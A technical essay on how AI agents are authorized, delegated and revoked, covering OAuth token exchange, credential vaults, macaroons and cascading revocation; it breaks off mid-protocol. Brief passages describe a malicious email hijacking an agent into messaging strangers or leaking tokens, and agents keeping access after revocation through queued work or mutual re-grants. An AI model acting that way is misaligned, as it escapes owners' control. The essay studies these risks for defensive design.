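Suppose Ana and her husband Tomas share a bank account, and Ana wants an agent to track their spending. Does Tomas have to agree?

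Australia's Consumer Data Right, which lets customers have a bank send their data to another company, has rules for a similar case. A joint account has one of three settings. Under *pre-approval*, the default, any one holder can authorise sharing without the others (Data Standards Body, 2021). Under *co-approval*, the other holders have to approve too, and under *non-disclosure* the bank shares nothing.

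Under Australia's Consumer Data Right, one holder of a joint account can make its data-sharing setting more restrictive alone but can only propose a less restrictive one, according to the Data Standards Body's guidelines. Once a holder has switched sharing off, it can resume only if all the holders agree, according to CDR Support, the scheme's help service.

The default is less cautious, because one holder can expose both people's transactions. Credit Union SA emails both holders when one of them shares the data, but only if they have notifications switched on (*How can the data from a Joint Account be shared*). If Tomas has switched his off, he may not know there is any sharing to stop. These rules cover data sharing. If an agent could also make payments, there would be good reason to ask both holders, since a payment may be impossible to recover.

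Sharing an agent is different from sharing an account. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent authorization for it remains valid. That works well when two colleagues use one scheduling agent, because one can withdraw without cutting off the other. On a joint account, Tomas could not stop the agent from reading the transactions by withdrawing his authorization, because it would still have Ana's.

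### When the owner leaves or is locked out

If Ana forgets her password and loses her phone, her agents may keep using their refresh tokens to access her account for weeks while she can't sign in to stop them.

Because of this asymmetry, the service could pause her agents on fairly weak evidence, such as a code she printed when she signed up, but require strong evidence before it resumes them or gives her back control. A thief who found the code could pause her agents for a few days but couldn't use them. Account recovery should have the strictest check, because whoever passes it gets every power in the owner's column.

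In a firm, an agent may outlast the person responsible for it. When an Entra sponsor leaves, her agents pass to her manager, who may never have heard of them. According to Microsoft's deployment guidance, unless the organisation has set up the right workflows, nobody is alerted to the transfer and the agents keep their permissions. Microsoft's guide to those workflows lists the transfer itself as a task that an administrator has to select, so it is less clear how much happens automatically. Either way, an administrator should set up an email telling the manager about the transfer before anyone leaves.

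Some firms may already have such agents. Rencore's governance software counts each agent's owners and sponsors whose accounts are deactivated. If an agent's only sponsor is in that count, nobody on file except administrators can log in and stop it. A cautious firm could pause the agent until someone accepts responsibility for it, though that might interrupt work others rely on.

### The cost of letting many people stop an agent

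Each additional person who can stop an agent increases the risk that someone will stop it wrongly. An Entra agent can have up to 100 sponsors, of which five can be groups, and every member of a sponsoring group has a sponsor's rights. In a large firm, hundreds of people might be able to disable one agent. A resentful colleague could disable it repeatedly, and an owner would have to re-enable it each time until someone revoked that person's sponsor rights.

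Stopping agents can also be harder to undo than it looks. If someone deletes an Entra blueprint, Microsoft's software then deletes every agent made from it. Microsoft allows 30 days to restore the blueprint, but restoring it doesn't bring back agents already deleted, which someone has to restore one at a time. An administrator can also block tokens for every agent in the organisation with a single policy, as Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains. EntraDiff's *Service Dependencies* (2026) notes a warning in the updated guidance that running agents might begin to fail.

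Banks have long faced this trade-off with joint accounts. If one holder of a joint account at neon, a Swiss banking app, reports a dispute, the bank freezes all outgoing payments, including recurring ones, and lifts the freeze only with both holders' written permission, according to neon's *What happens in the event of a dispute?*. Such a freeze protects the money from a partner who might empty the account, but Rest Less, a British advice site, warns that an ex who wants to make life difficult can refuse to agree to lift it.

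Regulators try to limit the harm from freezing a disputed account, but they disagree about whether the bank must warn the holders first. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman expects a bank to check that the dispute is genuine, tell both sides what they must do to lift the freeze, and keep the freeze no longer than necessary. The bank doesn't have to give warning, since that would give a holder time to withdraw the money. Banco de España's *Blocking an account owing to a disagreement between the holders* says the bank must give notice first, because returned payments can cause losses. If the holders can't agree, both authorities point them to the courts.

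Pausing an agent usually does less harm than freezing an account, because the owner can still do the work herself. If the assistant service pauses agent B, Ana can send her own mail. So it is reasonable to let more people pause an agent than freeze an account, as long as someone can take over the agent's work. This reasoning fails for an agent that pays a thousand salaries overnight, or for one that watches for fraud, which an attacker might switch off first.

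For agents like these, a firm could let a small group on duty stop them and tell the owner at once who did it and why. Deleting and disconnecting should require more authority than pausing because they take longer to undo. The firm should also check that the people on duty can use the control. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* warns that automatic changes to a sponsoring group's membership may not take effect for up to 24 hours. Someone who joins the group on the morning of an emergency may be unable to stop the agent until the next day.

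## How do access tokens show who granted access and who is acting?

Suppose Ana finds a message in her sent folder that she didn't write, and asks her mail provider who sent it. If agent B sent it with a token that carries only Ana's name, the provider's log lists Ana as the sender. The provider can't tell from the log whether the message came from agent B or from a thief who has her password.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a January 2020 IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes *impersonation* from *delegation*. Under impersonation, the agent has some of Ana's rights, and whoever receives its token treats it as Ana. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both Ana and the agent. An impersonation token can still limit access through a narrow scope and a short life, but it doesn't show that the agent is the one acting.

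Ordinary OAuth falls between the two, because the mail provider can identify the assistant service but not the agent.

Impersonation can also hurt the owner directly. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an August draft submitted to the IETF, describes a hypothetical case in which a man's research agent downloads hundreds of papers from a database under his login. The database wrongly classifies the traffic as an attack and locks the account, which shuts him out too. If the database could identify the agent, it could slow the agent's downloads without affecting the man's access.

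In a medical example from South and colleagues, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as if it could do whatever a doctor can. The patient's file includes a video assessment, which the agent can't process because it handles only text. The agent bases its diagnosis on the rest of the file, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end of the diagnosis. If the agent's credentials had described its limits, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

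### A token with two names

Here is a simplified token for agent B:

```
{
  "iss": "mail-provider-login",
  "aud": "mail-provider-api",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-b" },
  "scope": "send-mail",
  "exp": 1791367200
}
```

The first two fields identify the server that issued the token and the service that should accept it. The "sub" field, short for subject, names Ana, whose authority the agent is using. The "act" field names the actor, agent B. Without this field, the token would be an impersonation token. The last field is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:00 UTC on 7 October 2026. The issuer typically signs the token so the mail provider can detect any change to it.

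A token's "sub" field can identify Ana even if she never consented to the access. Under Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an administrator grants the access and Ana never sees a consent screen. To find out who granted access, someone has to check the permission record.

The name in the "act" field may not identify exactly which software is acting. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, and the running process. One configuration can run as thousands of processes at once, and its instructions can change while its credentials stay the same. The name "agent-b" might therefore refer to different software from one day to the next.

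Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed passwords for software, and the rest let agents use credentials made for people. Organisations in the last two groups have nothing reliable to put in the "act" field.

### How token exchange works

Software can obtain a token with two names through *token exchange*, in which an authorization server takes existing tokens and issues a new one. For agent B, it could go like this:

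1. The assistant service sends a request to the mail provider's authorization server and proves its own identity. It encloses a *subject token*, which represents Ana, and an *actor token*, which represents agent B. It can also specify where it wants to use the new token and with what scope.
2. The authorization server checks that both tokens are valid. Ana's token may contain a "may_act" field that names agent B as someone allowed to act for her, and the server can check that too.
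3. The server applies its own policy, which may lead it to refuse the request or allow less than the service asked for.
4. If it agrees, it returns the new token. It must state the token's scope if that differs from the one requested.
5. Agent B's software presents the new token to the mail provider's resource server, which can now apply rules to agent B alone, such as a limit of fifty messages an hour.

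Whoever fills in the "may_act" field decides who may act for Ana, so it belongs to the power to grant.

The actor token is optional. In one example from Jones and colleagues, the client supplies only a subject token, and the new token names only the user. In another, the client supplies both tokens, and the new token names both the user and the actor. A developer who forgets the actor token therefore gets impersonation, and may not notice because everything still works. Even when the client supplies both tokens, the authorization server determines whether the new token names both parties.

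Token exchange can also limit the damage from a stolen token. In another of their examples, a service receives a user's token and exchanges it for one that works for 60 seconds at a single back-end service. But the standard lets servers accept exchange requests from clients that haven't proved their identity. Jones and colleagues warn that anyone with a stolen token could then exchange it for others.

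### What a service may do with a longer chain

If agent B hands part of its work to agent C, the new token can record both:

```
"sub": "ana",
"act": {
  "sub": "agent-c",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-b" }
}
```

The outermost actor, agent C, is the current one, and earlier actors are nested further inside. Jones and colleagues require a service to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are there only for information and must not affect the decision.

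So the mail provider may refuse a request because it distrusts agent C, but not because agent B, which passed on the work, was found to be compromised. Agent B's name is in the token, but the provider can only log it.

The rule makes more sense if the authorization server checks every handover. When agent C needs its token, the old token identifies agent B and the actor token identifies agent C, so the server can decide whether B may hand work to C. These checks don't help if agent B misbehaves later, or if a server in the chain approves handovers without checking them.

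Chen and colleagues are right that no standard covers how to verify a chain of nested actors, but the nesting itself has been in the standard since 2020, contrary to their claim. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) write more precisely in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that token exchange has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain over several exchanges. The mail provider has to trust the authorization server about what happened earlier.

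### A delegation that the owner signs

In the tokens above, an authorization server vouches that agent B acts for Ana. South and colleagues, in their January 2025 preprint, propose that Ana vouch for it herself. Their design builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth for logging people in, and uses three tokens:

- The *user token* identifies Ana. OpenID Connect providers already issue this kind of token when somebody logs in.
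- The *agent token* identifies agent B and can describe its capabilities, its limits and its links to other systems.
- The *delegation token* authorizes agent B to act for Ana. It carries her digital signature, an expiry time or another condition on its validity, and any limits on scope. It can also summarise the agent's goal.

The delegation token refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a *hash* of each (a short code computed from the token's contents). Agent C couldn't use agent B's delegation token, because the hash of agent C's own token wouldn't match the one in the delegation token.

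Ana logs in to her OpenID provider, registers agent B there and issues the delegation token. The assistant service could handle the registration in the background. A booking site that receives the tokens checks Ana's signature and confirms that the delegation token points to valid user and agent tokens.

This design shows who granted access more reliably than an "act" field does, because the assistant service cannot invent a delegation without Ana's signature. But signing requires a cryptographic key, and few people manage their own. If the assistant service kept Ana's key and signed for her, the signature would prove only that the service requested the token. A key on her phone that works only with her fingerprint would be safer.

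South's white paper, which the OpenID Foundation published in October 2025, focuses more on what existing standards can already do. It finds that OAuth works well for an agent that uses several tools inside one organisation while the user is present. OAuth may fall short when an agent works unattended, crosses into other organisations or serves several people at once. An agent in a team's group chat, for example, takes instructions from people with different permissions. A token with one name in its "sub" field doesn't fit that case well, and South knows of no widely used protocol that supports it.

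South also recommends separating the software that intercepts each request from the software that decides whether to allow it. The interceptor can then log the names of both the user and the agent from the token. It can also support older systems by accepting a detailed agent token and passing on the simple API key they require. Those systems then receive neither name, so the interceptor's log may be the only record of which agent acted.

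### Keeping the secret away from the agent

A *credential vault* goes a step further and keeps the credentials where the agent can't see them. The agent holds only a reference, such as "Ana's mailbox", which is useless anywhere else. When agent B sends a message, the process looks like this:

1. Agent B asks the vault to send the message through "Ana's mailbox".
2. The vault confirms that the request comes from agent B and finds the permission that lets it send mail.
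3. The vault adds the access token and forwards the request to the mail provider.
4. The vault returns the provider's answer to agent B without the token.

A malicious email can't persuade agent B to reveal a token it never had. The vault also helps with Gmail's drafts scope, which allows sending too. If agent A tries to send a draft, the vault blocks the request because agent A has no permission to send, even though the token would have allowed it.

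The alternative to access tokens can be much worse. Chen and colleagues describe a woman who wants her agent to file notes with a service that has no authorization server. Her only practical option is to copy an API key into the agent's settings. The key lasts a long time, gives full access, and is invisible to her after setup.

A vault doesn't stop agent B from misusing access it legitimately has. If an email tricks the agent into writing to a stranger, the vault will send the message because agent B is allowed to send mail. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system, SUDP, that ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation. The vault then carries out only the matching operation, so approval for a message to the hotel can't cover one to a stranger.

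Limits like these can get lost on the way from the permission record to the token. Ana's grant for the conference trip lets agent B write only to the organisers and the hotel. If the assistant service turns that into a token with the scope "send mail", the mail provider can check the token perfectly and still deliver a message to anyone. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement like this:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ Allowed(P)

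P is the policy that Ana approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E gives the effects they let through, and α translates those effects into the terms of the policy. The condition is that Ana's policy must allow every one of those effects. A message to a stranger breaks this condition even if every component worked correctly. Blocking a permitted message doesn't break it, though Ana loses some useful work.

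Vaults have their own drawbacks. A vault can check only the requests that pass through it. A vault that holds thousands of customers' tokens is an attractive target for attackers. If the vault uses the same token for both of Ana's agents, the mail provider still can't tell the agents apart.

### Passing on part of one's authority

To give a helper less authority than its own, agent B can ask the authorization server for a more limited token through token exchange. South notes that this keeps policy in one place and simplifies revocation, but adds a delay to every handover. The 2020 standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower, so the server's policy determines whether it is.

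Agent B could also narrow the token without contacting anyone. *Macaroons* are tokens designed for this. A macaroon carries a list of conditions, called *caveats*, and a signature computed from them one after another. The computation uses HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code and is infeasible to reverse.

Suppose Ana's calendar provider has a secret key K and gives agent B a macaroon with the signature s₀. Agent B adds a caveat for agent C, and agent C adds another for a helper of its own:

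- s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "free times only")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "until Friday 18:00")

Agent B gives agent C the identifier, the first caveat and s₁, but keeps s₀. Agent C can use s₁ to add caveats, but it can't remove "free times only" because that would require s₀, which it can't compute from s₁. The calendar provider knows K, so it can recompute every signature and compare the last one with the signature it received. It can also check that the request meets every caveat.

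This proves that nobody has widened the access, but it doesn't prove who is using it. Anyone who has the macaroon can use it within its caveats, unless a caveat requires the holder to prove that it is agent C. According to South, fitting such tokens into existing web standards and revoking them are both still open problems.

The mathematics also doesn't ensure that the first restriction on access fits the task. Zhou and Zhang describe research systems in which software picks a scope by comparing its meaning with that of the task. If the software picks "read the whole calendar" for a task that needs only free times, the access is too wide from the start, even though no later agent can widen it.

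Several competing IETF drafts would extend OAuth to narrow a token's privileges or better record the chain of delegation. One lets a client create a subordinate token that carries only some of its own privileges. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "delegation_chain" field that records each handover in a form others can verify. Prasad and colleagues define six ways to represent a chain, some of which reveal only part of it. That could matter for privacy, since a full chain might show a hotel every company involved in planning Ana's trip.

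*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a more basic problem, the lack of a consistent way to describe an actor across different kinds of token. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, a July 2026 draft, describes how to combine several extensions into one system. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless updated, and many never become standards, so a developer who builds on one of these today may have to start again.

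### Two agents and one purchase

Narrowing checks each token only against the one it came from, so it doesn't limit what several agents do in total. Zhou and Zhang illustrate the problem with a task that allows one purchase. Suppose Ana wants a suitcase, and her assistant service sends agents D and E to search different shops. Each gets a token for one purchase, which is no more than the task allows. If each buys a suitcase, Ana ends up with two, even though neither agent exceeded its limit.

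If the task allows L purchases and agent i may make lᵢ of them, narrowing requires only that each lᵢ ≤ L, so narrowing alone would let n agents make up to n × L purchases. Ana's instruction requires l₁ + l₂ + … ≤ L.

Dividing a limit between agents in advance would stop them from exceeding it together, but some limits, such as one suitcase, can't be divided. Dividing money can also block purchases that fit within the total. Chen and colleagues imagine a traveller who allows 100 units for a trip, with one agent booking the flight and another the hotel. If the flight agent gets 60 and the hotel agent gets 40, they can't overspend, but they also can't book a flight for 70 and a hotel for 25, though the total is only 95.

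A shared counter keeps the whole limit available to both agents. It has to be outside them, because each holds its own copy of any limit written into a token. It must also do more than report a number. If agents D and E both read "one left" before either buys, they will both go ahead. Zhou and Zhang therefore require checking and reserving to happen in one indivisible step:

1. The counter stands at one. Agent D asks to reserve a purchase, and the counter drops to zero in the same step.
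2. Agent E asks and gets a refusal.
3. Agent D orders the suitcase. If the shop confirms the order, the reservation counts as used. If the shop confirms that the order failed, the counter goes back to one.
4. If the shop doesn't answer, the reservation stays in place until somebody finds out what happened.

The last step matters because the order may have gone through even though the reply was lost. A normal program would repeat the request with the same identification number, so the shop could recognise the duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead change its plan, for example by trying another shop, which has no record of the first order. The counter remains at zero, so it still prevents the agent from buying a second suitcase.

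Ana's assistant service could keep the counter in its credential vault, since every purchase already passes through it. Keeping one counter is harder when the agents belong to different companies. According to Chen and colleagues, no standard lets authorizations in separately run systems refer to and enforce the same total. *DAAP* (Kumar, 2026), an August draft that covers narrowing permissions through token exchange, leaves budget ledgers and credential vaults to separate specifications.

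### Is OAuth enough for agents?

Kasselman and colleagues think developers can apply or extend existing standards, including OAuth, and don't need new protocols. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an insider's account of how their draft came about, complains that new proposals for agent identity kept starting from first principles and reinventing token formats that already worked at enormous scale. It concludes that the necessary standards exist but still have to be put together.

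Chen and colleagues disagree, arguing that OAuth is designed for a user to approve a fixed list of scopes at the start, while an agent finds out what it needs as it works. In their example, Alice asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic. On Tuesday, after finding a park, it asks for two more scopes, one to book it and one to write to her calendar. The consent screen shows the scopes but not the picnic, the name of the park or the fee. Alice can only accept or refuse, and the request might look like phishing to her.

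OAuth's extensions solve part of this. One, Rich Authorization Requests, lets an agent ask for permission to make a specific payment to a specific recipient. Chen and colleagues object that the agent must know the details when it asks. That matters little here, because the assistant can wait until Tuesday, when it knows the park and the price. Their stronger objection is that OAuth has no standard way to attach Monday's instruction to Tuesday's request so that the authorization server can verify it and show it to Alice. They suggest letting her set bounds in advance, such as $100 within ten miles, and having the server check each later request against them.

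Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that a token's contents stay fixed once a server has issued it. They would store each delegation as a relationship with conditions, which the system checks at every request. For example, a condition could let an employee's agent read her mailbox only while the agent is running inside the company's network. OAuth partly addresses this objection. A service can check a token with the authorization server each time someone uses it, and Jones and colleagues define the "act" field for the server's replies too. This extra check takes time, and the server would still need rules about networks and other conditions.

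Otsuka and colleagues rate OAuth as a partial solution because it handles one handover well but not several. They conclude that identity for agents needs a design from first principles. IDPro complains about this kind of conclusion.

Both camps have commercial interests. Kasselman's co-authors include employees of Okta and Ping Identity, which sell identity products built on the existing standards. Ibrahim and Li work for Huawei, as does one of Chen's co-authors. The camps also overlap, since Aaron Parecki of Okta signed both Kasselman's draft and the one by Liu and colleagues that adds a new field for chains. So some of the argument is about whether adding a field extends OAuth or concedes that OAuth was inadequate.

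Existing standards are probably enough for Ana's mailbox and two agents at one service, if the mail provider supports token exchange. The case for a new standard is strongest when organisations deal with each other for the first time. Chen and colleagues describe a supplier that receives an order from the agent of a manufacturer it has never dealt with. The supplier needs to know who runs the agent, which employee it acts for, whether it may place this order, and whether that authority is still valid. It also needs to decide without contacting the manufacturer's systems, which may be slow or unreachable. OAuth's method for linking two organisations requires their authorization servers to trust each other already.

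### The NIST project

NIST could help settle which standards developers should use, but its project on agent identity is at an early stage. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which works with companies on practical security guidance, has published a concept paper. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues rated the paper "directional", their label for documents that have sound ideas but don't tell developers how to implement them.

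They also list an AI Agent Standards Initiative from February 2026, run by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Booth's ten tenets for NIST are principles too, so a developer who wants a token that names both Ana and agent B still has to choose between the 2020 standard and the unfinished drafts.

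## What does revoking an agent's access stop, and how soon?

At 10:00, agent B's software gets a new access token for Ana's mailbox. At 10:05 Ana sees strange messages going out and clicks "Revoke". How many more messages agent B can send depends on which credentials that click invalidates and how often the mail provider checks them.

Revoking access first changes the permission record at the assistant service. If all of agent B's requests go through the service's credential vault, and the vault checks the record on every request, the next request fails. But a token may have leaked, or a developer may have given agent B's software its own copy. To stop requests that bypass the vault, the assistant service has to get the mail provider to reject the token.

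### Revoking a token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way to revoke a token. The client, here the assistant service, sends the token to a dedicated address at the authorization server and proves its identity. The server confirms that it issued the token to that client, then invalidates the token. Ana can't send this request herself, but the standard allows owners to revoke access by other means, such as a settings page at the mail provider.

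An agent usually has two tokens, and the effect depends on which one the service sends:

- If it sends the refresh token, the server *should* also invalidate every access token that came from the same authorization. This applies only to servers that can revoke access tokens, and the standard doesn't strictly require that ability. On a server without it, agent B can't renew its access, but its current access token works until it expires.
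- If it sends the access token, the server *may* revoke the refresh token too. If the server doesn't, the assistant service's software can use the refresh token to get a new access token a second later.

So the assistant service should revoke the refresh token and find out what its provider does with the access token, because providers differ. According to ezeep's *Token Revocation*, clients of that printing service can't revoke an access token, which may stay valid for up to an hour. The page tells clients not to use the access token after they revoke the refresh token, but that works only if the software Ana is trying to stop complies. Resend's *Revoke Token* says that revoking the refresh token ends every token issued under the same authorization. MyFitnessPal's *Revoking Tokens* says that revoking either token also revokes the other, but warns that the company's servers may briefly accept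 revoked tokens while their caches update.

A provider can also revoke too much. Connect2id's *OAuth 2.0 token revocation endpoint* describes a server that, when one token is revoked, revokes all the tokens the client holds for that user. If Ana's mail provider worked this way, revoking agent B's token would also cut off agent A, because both agents belong to the same OAuth client.

The server's success reply can mislead the assistant service. Under the standard, the server reports success even if the token it receives is already invalid, since nobody can use that token anyway. If the service mistakenly sends an outdated refresh token, it also gets a success reply, but the current refresh token still works.

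### Why a revoked token may still work

Many access tokens are self-contained, like the one with two names in the previous section. The mail provider's resource server checks the token's signature and expiry time without having to contact the authorization server. Revoking a token doesn't change it, so a server that makes only these two checks will accept agent B's token until 11:00. If agent B acts once every ten seconds, it can act 330 times in those 55 minutes.

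Three common methods shorten the delay. With *introspection*, the resource server checks the token with the authorization server at every request or, to save time, reuses each answer for a set period, such as 60 seconds. With *short lifetimes*, tokens expire so quickly that revocation matters less. With *pushed signals*, the authorization server notifies the resource servers as soon as a token is revoked.

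This is how they would compare for agent B. All the figures are invented:

| How the mail provider checks tokens | Latest time it accepts agent B's token | Most actions after 10:05 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry, 60-minute tokens | 11:00 | 330 |
| Signature and expiry, 5-minute tokens | 10:10 | 30 |
| Introspection, remembering answers for 60 seconds | 10:06 | 6 |
| Pushed signal that takes 5 seconds to arrive | 5 seconds after 10:05 | 1 |
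| Introspection at every request | 10:05 | 0 |

A preprint by Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, gives a formula for budgeting this risk:

actions after revocation = v × (T + d)

Here v is the agent's rate of action, T is the lifetime of an access token and d is the time the revocation takes to reach every server. The formula uses the full lifetime because a server might issue a new token just before the revocation reaches it. With 60-minute tokens and a one-minute delay, agent B could act 0.1 × (3,600 + 60) = 366 times.

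Faster revocation has drawbacks. Introspection at every request slows agent B, and stops it completely if the authorization server is down. Cutting the token lifetime from 60 minutes to five raises the number of tokens issued over 30 days from 720 to 8,640. A pushed revocation signal can get lost, in which case the resource server accepts the token until it expires. Lodderstedt and colleagues noted in 2013 that such signals had no standard yet.

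The designers of System R, a research database at IBM, accepted a similar delay. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes how the system checked a user's permission once per transaction (a group of commands that belong together) and stored the result. A revocation after the check had no effect until the transaction ended. Griffiths and Wade reasoned that people use tables often and revoke access rarely, so checking every time would waste effort.

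The number of actions is only a rough guide to the harm, since one payment can matter more than 300 calendar lookups. A provider could use introspection when an agent sends mail and rely on token expiry when it reads free times.

### What "revoke all" leaves out

If Ana's employer suspects a break-in, an administrator may want to cut off every outside application at once. Chen and colleagues point out that OAuth has no standard request for revoking all of a user's tokens, or all the tokens issued to one client, so each provider has to build its own control.

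Buildkite, a service that companies use to build and test software, has a button that lets an administrator revoke the organisation's existing OAuth access and refresh tokens without contacting support, according to its *Revoke OAuth access for your organization*. This includes the administrator's own tokens and the connections used by Buildkite's command-line tool and remote MCP server. The affected integrations stop working until users authorize them again.

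The button doesn't affect:

- personal API access tokens
- agent tokens (a Buildkite "agent" is a program that runs build jobs, with no AI required)
- browser sessions
- OAuth tokens issued without a refresh token
- access to other organisations
- authorizations that users give after the administrator confirms the revocation

An AI agent connected through MCP would therefore lose its access, but one with a personal API token in its settings would keep it. An agent that works in a logged-in browser would also keep its access, and it might authorize a new connection minutes after the administrator ended the old ones. Revocation runs in the background, so some tokens may not stop working immediately. Buildkite publishes the exceptions, so an administrator can deal with them separately.

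### Revoking access that an agent passed on

If agent B has let agent C read a calendar and then loses its own access, the system needs a rule for whether agent C loses access too. Under the rule that Griffiths and Wade proposed for System R, revoking a permission should leave the system as if nobody had ever granted it. Agent B could not have passed on a permission it never had, so agent C also loses access, as does anyone who got it from agent C. This is called *cascading revocation*. A recipient who also has the permission from an independent source keeps it.

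The order of events can change the result. Suppose Ana and Tomas both own a family calendar:

1. At 9:00, Ana lets agent B read the calendar and pass that permission on.
2. At 9:10, agent B passes it on to agent C.
3. At 9:20, Tomas gives agent B the same permission that Ana did.
4. At 9:30, Ana revokes hers.

Agent B keeps its access because Tomas also gave it permission, at 9:20. Agent C loses its access because, without Ana's permission, agent B would have had nothing to pass on at 9:10. Griffiths and Wade's algorithm uses the time of each grant to determine this. It finds the earliest permission agent B still has, from 9:20, and revokes everything agent B granted before then. It then does the same for each recipient who has lost a permission.

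The grant times also prevent agents from preserving each other's access after an owner's grant is revoked. Suppose Tomas wasn't involved, and agent C had granted the permission back to agent B at 9:15. A simpler algorithm that checked only whether agent B still had a grant from somebody would find agent C's and stop, so both agents could keep reading the calendar without a grant from an owner. Griffiths and Wade's algorithm removes agent C's access first, because agent B granted it at 9:10, before agent C's 9:15 grant. It then removes the grant that agent C made in return.

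Owners don't always want revocation to cascade. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) added a kind of revocation that doesn't. *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* (Cramer and Casini) contrasts an employee who moves to another job, whose earlier grants should stay in place, with a user who has abused his rights. Similarly, if Ana replaces agent B with a newer model, she may want B's helpers to keep the access B granted them. If a malicious email has hijacked B, she should distrust everything B granted.

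Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified the possibilities. As Cramer and Casini describe it, the classification has three dimensions:

- *Propagation*: a local revocation affects only the direct recipient, while a global one also affects everyone who got access through that recipient.
- *Dominance*: a weak revocation leaves alone any permissions that the recipient has from other people. A strong one removes those too, if the people who granted them depend on the revoker for their own rights.
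- *Resilience*: a revocation that just deletes a permission lets someone else grant it again. A resilient one adds a prohibition that overrides new grants until somebody lifts it.

The three dimensions, with two choices in each, give eight kinds of revocation. Ana would want a global, strong and resilient revocation for a hijacked agent B, so that no other agent with the power to grant access could restore it. A local, weak deletion would be enough for an agent she is only replacing.

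Cramer and Casini found several faults in these definitions. One is that the result can depend on who acts first. Suppose Ana has directly given agents B and C the same access, and B is about to grant it to C again. If Ana performs a strong, global deletion of B's access before B makes that grant, C is unaffected, but if she does so afterward, C loses its access, including what Ana gave it herself. Agents that act within seconds could make such races more common. Cramer and Casini also argue that a revocation can't be both weak and resilient, because it would have to both leave other people's grants alone and override them.

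### When two people have authorized the same agent

VERA, the system from the joint-account example, calculates exactly which agents should lose access. Liu and colleagues draw each delegation as an arrow, from an owner to an agent or from one agent to another. An agent has authority if at least one path of valid arrows leads to it from an owner. If somebody withdraws the delegation e from the graph G, the agents that should lose authority are:

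T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

In words, these are the agents that a path reached before the withdrawal and that no path reaches afterwards.

Two simpler methods can stop too many agents or too few. A *tree cascade* removes the agent whose authorization was withdrawn and every agent below it. If Ana withdraws her authorization from an agent that Tomas also authorized, the agent stops working for him too. The other method removes only the agents in one company's records, so it can miss a helper agent at another company.

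Liu and colleagues tested VERA on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building multi-agent systems, and ran each combination 20 times. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. In 320 withdrawals selected because they left a shared agent with another valid source, VERA always preserved the agent and the tree cascade never did. Over a larger set of 1,960 withdrawals, the tree cascade removed exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases and the single-company method in 49.0%.

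VERA's perfect score mainly shows that the software follows the formula, because the formula also defined the right answers. The workflows were controlled tests, so they don't show how often real agents share helpers.

When several people revoke an agent's access at the same moment, software that calculates each revocation separately can leave the access in place. Suppose Ana and Tomas are the only people who have authorized an agent, and both withdraw. Considered alone, each withdrawal leaves the agent with the other person's authorization, so software that adds up the two results revokes nothing, even though the agent no longer has any authorization. In tests on random graphs, calculating withdrawals separately missed at least one agent about 21% of the time. The software has to remove all the withdrawn authorizations first and then check which agents can still be reached through those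 that remain.

VERA and the 1976 Griffiths-Wade rule can give different results. In the family calendar example, VERA would let agent C keep its access, because a path now leads from Tomas through agent B to agent C. The 1976 rule would remove it, because agent B didn't have Tomas's permission at 9:10. Tomas might be happy for agent B to use helpers, or he might never have heard of agent C, so neither rule suits every case.

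The formula also assumes that an agent needs only one valid authorization. If both holders of an account must agree, either one withdrawing consent should end the agent's access, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this would need a different formula. They also do not settle how quickly the companies involved learn of a revocation.

### Has the agent's authority really ended?

Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in a preprint, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, that even if the assistant service has cancelled an agent's task, seen its process exit and revoked its tokens, this doesn't prove that the agent's authority has ended.

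Their counterexample involves a reservation and a queued message. In Ana's case, agent B might reserve a hotel room at 10:03 and leave a message in a booking company's queue, asking it to confirm the room at noon. At 10:05 Ana stops the agent, and the service receives all three signs that it has stopped. At noon the booking company's software still confirms the room, because it checked agent B's token when it accepted the message and doesn't check again.

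Each of the three signs covers only part of what Ana wants to know. In MCP and in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, cancellation is a request that the other side tries to carry out, so an acknowledgement doesn't mean the work has stopped. When a process exits, any others running elsewhere continue. Revoking a token invalidates it, but the agent may already have used it to get another credential or start work that needs no further check.

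Zhu and Wang propose a protocol with six steps, which can be grouped into four:

1. **The cut.** Each owner's authorization has a version number. The cut permanently retires the current number and records which messages between services are still outstanding. From then on, nobody can issue or widen access under the old number, but work that is already under way can still get through.
2. **The fences.** Every service where the agent could cause an effect puts up a fence, which rejects any later attempt that relies on the old number. The booking company would need its fence at the point where it confirms the room. If a service accepted something before its fence went up, it has to issue a receipt for it.
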